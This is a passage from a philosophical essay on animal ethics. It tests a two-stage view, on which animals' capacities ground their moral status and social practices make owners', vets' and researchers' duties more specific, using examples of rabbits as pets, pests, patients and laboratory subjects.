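Some practices seem to create new reasons, whereas the third premise is that practices make existing reasons more specific. Suppose the pet rabbit dies. The family buries it under the apple tree, and the daughter would be appalled if her mother put it in the bin. The dead rabbit can't feel pain and has no future to protect, so it is hard to find an earlier reason that the burial makes more specific.

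A defender could say that burying the rabbit shows respect for what it was. McMahan says something similar about why he wouldn't eat his own dog. But the garden rabbit was the same kind of animal, and hardly anyone thinks the veterinarian must bury every dead rabbit she finds. She may owe the burial to her daughter instead, but that would be an odd explanation to give the girl, who thinks the burial is for the rabbit.

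Some new reasons don't count against the third premise. People had no reason to drive on the left before they agreed to, and the agreement created one only because they already had a reason to avoid collisions. Similarly, a clinic's rules create the veterinarian's duty to check on her patient at midnight, but they do so because somebody has to make sure the rabbit isn't in pain.

The hermit who fed an injured rabbit until it could no longer live outdoors raises a different difficulty. He has a specific duty to go on feeding it, yet he has never heard of pets and belongs to no practice of keeping them. Palmer can explain this duty, because the hermit made the rabbit dependent on him. The third premise is therefore too narrow, and should also mention what particular people have done to particular animals. With this correction, practices explain fewer duties, since owners would have many of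 their duties even if nobody shared the idea of a pet. And if May is right that relational reasons don't reduce to reasons based on capacities, some of these duties do not come from the first stage at all.

### How much a rabbit counts

The first premise explains why a rabbit counts but not how much. Singer and Kagan could agree on every fact about a rabbit's mind and still disagree about how much it counts. Suppose the veterinarian has one dose left, and a dog arrives in as much pain as the rabbit. Kagan places dogs one level above rabbits in his illustration, so for him the dog's pain presumably matters more. A unitarian would say the two pains matter equally and might choose between the animals by tossing a coin.

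Kagan does not insist on the details. His illustration ranks rabbits above most birds, but when he describes common opinion at the end of *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he groups rabbits with chickens and mice. He also concedes that how many levels people can use is partly an empirical question. The best rules might in principle recognise only two levels, one for persons and one for all other animals, or even just one. He thinks this unlikely because it would underrate people's ability to tell animals apart.

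Practices rank animals, but if they also determined how much an animal counts, calling a rabbit a pest might reduce the weight of its pain almost to nothing. A defender of the two-stage view therefore has to settle that weight before appealing to practices.

The simplest first stage gives equally bad pains equal weight, as Singer does and as Sebo does by default. The veterinarian can then give her own patient the last dose because it is her patient, without having to believe that its pain matters more than another rabbit's. Kagan would need a more complicated first stage, in which we assign a value to each animal's status before asking who is responsible for the animal. Both versions are coherent, but the two-stage view gives no reason to prefer either.

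### Whether capacities really come first

Diamond and Crary would reject the first premise. Someone has to judge that pain matters morally and the colour of a rabbit's fur doesn't, and people learn to make such judgements by taking part in practices. For instance, comparing cows with babies persuades only people who already cherish babies. Linder notes that from a Wittgensteinian perspective even "sentient being" can be seen as an ordinary conception, since its meaning depends on how people use it. The first stage would then also be a practice, one that scientists and philosophers share.

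In *Affirming animal rights, anthropocentrically*, Zanghellini (2025) suggests how to accept much of this without giving up the premise. People can understand the world only through human senses, feelings and ideas, and Zanghellini thinks this applies to all ethical thought, including thought that tries not to put humans at the centre. On this view, animals still have moral rights because their well-being matters independently of people's own, and human thinking lets people discover this but doesn't make it true.

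Crary could answer that people need a certain moral sensitivity to see that pain matters. That may be so, but the first premise concerns what makes the pain a reason to help, not how people come to recognise that reason.

This reply works much less well for capacities other than pain. Kagan's levels depend heavily on intelligence, and a sceptic may suspect that people rank animals by intelligence, rather than by sense of smell, because intelligence is what humans are good at. Kagan can say that intelligence makes a richer life possible, but what counts as a rich life is the sort of judgement that practices shape. The objection therefore gives defenders of the two-stage view a reason to put as little as possible into the first stage, and to start with pain.

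Zanghellini also holds that human interests have a special place in ethics and should take priority when vital interests conflict, as when a bear attacks someone. This doesn't follow from the fact that people think as humans. Zanghellini supports it partly by pointing out that other species also act for their own survival, but that is a weak argument, because people don't usually base their morals on how other animals behave.

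### Which practices are faithful

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, since without it "that's how we treat pests" would settle how we may treat those animals. Something other than the practice has to determine whether the practice responds faithfully to an animal's capacities.

Appealing to another practice doesn't solve the problem either. Linder imagines Steve, who runs a no-kill animal shelter and is also the council's animal-health officer. When a contagious disease spreads through the shelter, one job requires him to protect the animals and the other requires him to cull them. If practices were his only source of reasons, he could only choose on a whim. The rule that equals deserve equal treatment wouldn't help, since the veterinarian could follow it by treating all pests alike or by naming the garden rabbit and treating it like other pets.

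The standard must therefore come from the first stage, as it does when Linder tests ordinary conceptions against Regan's theory. Some practices would have to end, but others would only need reform. Keeping a rabbit might be acceptable if it has comfortable housing, and a gardener might still regard a rabbit as a pest as long as she makes her vegetables harder to reach.

A different theory would give different results. A fourth rabbit might live in a laboratory that studies how arthritis affects movement. Fischer, Palmer and Kasperbauer observe that researchers can easily get approval to withhold pain relief in such studies, because pain affects movement. The laboratory has roles and rules, and the reviewers who approve its work take pain into account. A utilitarian might accept withholding pain relief as a faithful response to the rabbit's capacity to suffer, if the research is likely to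 prevent enough pain elsewhere. Regan would say that the laboratory treats the rabbit as a mere resource. Since both start from what the rabbit can undergo, we can't choose between them by asking which response is faithful to its capacities. Anyone who applies the two-stage view to the laboratory therefore needs a separate moral theory.

One partial test of a practice doesn't require choosing a theory. If a practice responds to what animals feel, it should change when people change their minds about what animals feel. A clinic would stop buying painkillers for rabbits if it turned out that rabbits felt nothing. A shed full of caged hens could run much as it does now if hens felt nothing, so its routines can hardly be a response to their suffering. The test can't show that a practice is good, because a torturer's routine would also change if his victims felt nothing. But it does rule out the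 defence that factory farming is simply one society's way of giving hens what they are owed.

A standard can rule out bad practices without picking out a single best one, so several practices may be faithful at once. One town might pay for a rescue service while another trains volunteers, just as the Greeks and the Callatians may both have honoured their dead fathers.

### A combination, or capacities with rules of application

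David Killoren and Robert Streiffer study hybrid theories, such as Nozick's "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which would permit harming an animal, but not a person, for the greater good. They call a theory a genuine hybrid only if it applies different principles to different individuals *because* those individuals differ in moral status. A follower of Hare might think that all beings with interests have the same status, but recommend strict rights for humans and cost-benefit reasoning for animals because this does the most good. Killoren and Streiffer would call that theory an ersatz hybrid.

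A genuine hybrid must base a difference in status on some difference between the individuals. Killoren and Streiffer explore the idea that humans can value their own autonomy but other animals cannot, because other animals have no concept of it. They consider the argument incomplete, and it would face the usual objection that some humans also lack the concept. It also could not justify giving a pet rabbit a different status from a pest rabbit, since neither has a concept of autonomy.

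By this standard the two-stage view is an ersatz hybrid. The three rabbits have the same status and differ only in who must do what for them. The same is true of the animals under Sebo's different rules. Fischer, Palmer and Kasperbauer use "hybrid" more broadly, for any theory with different principles for different groups, but they too explain the differences partly by the psychology of the people who must follow the principles. Kagan is harder to place because he believes in real differences of status but puts all members of a species on one level for reasons to do with human limitations.

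How people treat animals does not show which kind of theory they accept. As Killoren and Streiffer point out, someone may refuse to kill one animal to save five because she thinks it has a right to life, or because she has learned to distrust such calculations. Similarly, a veterinarian who treats her own patients before other animals may think that they have a special claim on her, or that clinics work better if every veterinarian does this.

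If practices only put into effect what capacities already require, Singer could accept the two-stage view without giving up anything he believes. Diamond could not accept it, because she thinks practices help determine what sort of being people are dealing with. In this strict form, the two-stage view is a capacity-based account with rules for applying it. If some duties to animals instead begin with practices or relations, there are two sources of duty, but practices then no longer belong only to the second stage.

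Sebo describes a possibility in between, though he is discussing groups and their members. A nation's moral status might depend on that of its citizens without fully reducing to it. Duties to patients and pets might depend on capacities in a similar way. Nobody would owe a rabbit a midnight check if rabbits felt nothing, but studying rabbits would not be enough to work out that the check is due at midnight or who owes it.

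Specific norms about animals cannot be derived from capacities alone, but the rule to drive on the left cannot be derived from the danger of collisions either, and nobody regards that rule as a separate source of morality. To show that practices contribute more than this, their defenders need a duty to an animal that remains when its welfare is no longer at stake. The duty to bury a dead pet is one candidate. Another is the duty not to laugh at Gruen's chimpanzee when he makes the face his trainers taught him, if sanctuary visitors owe that to him and not just to one another.
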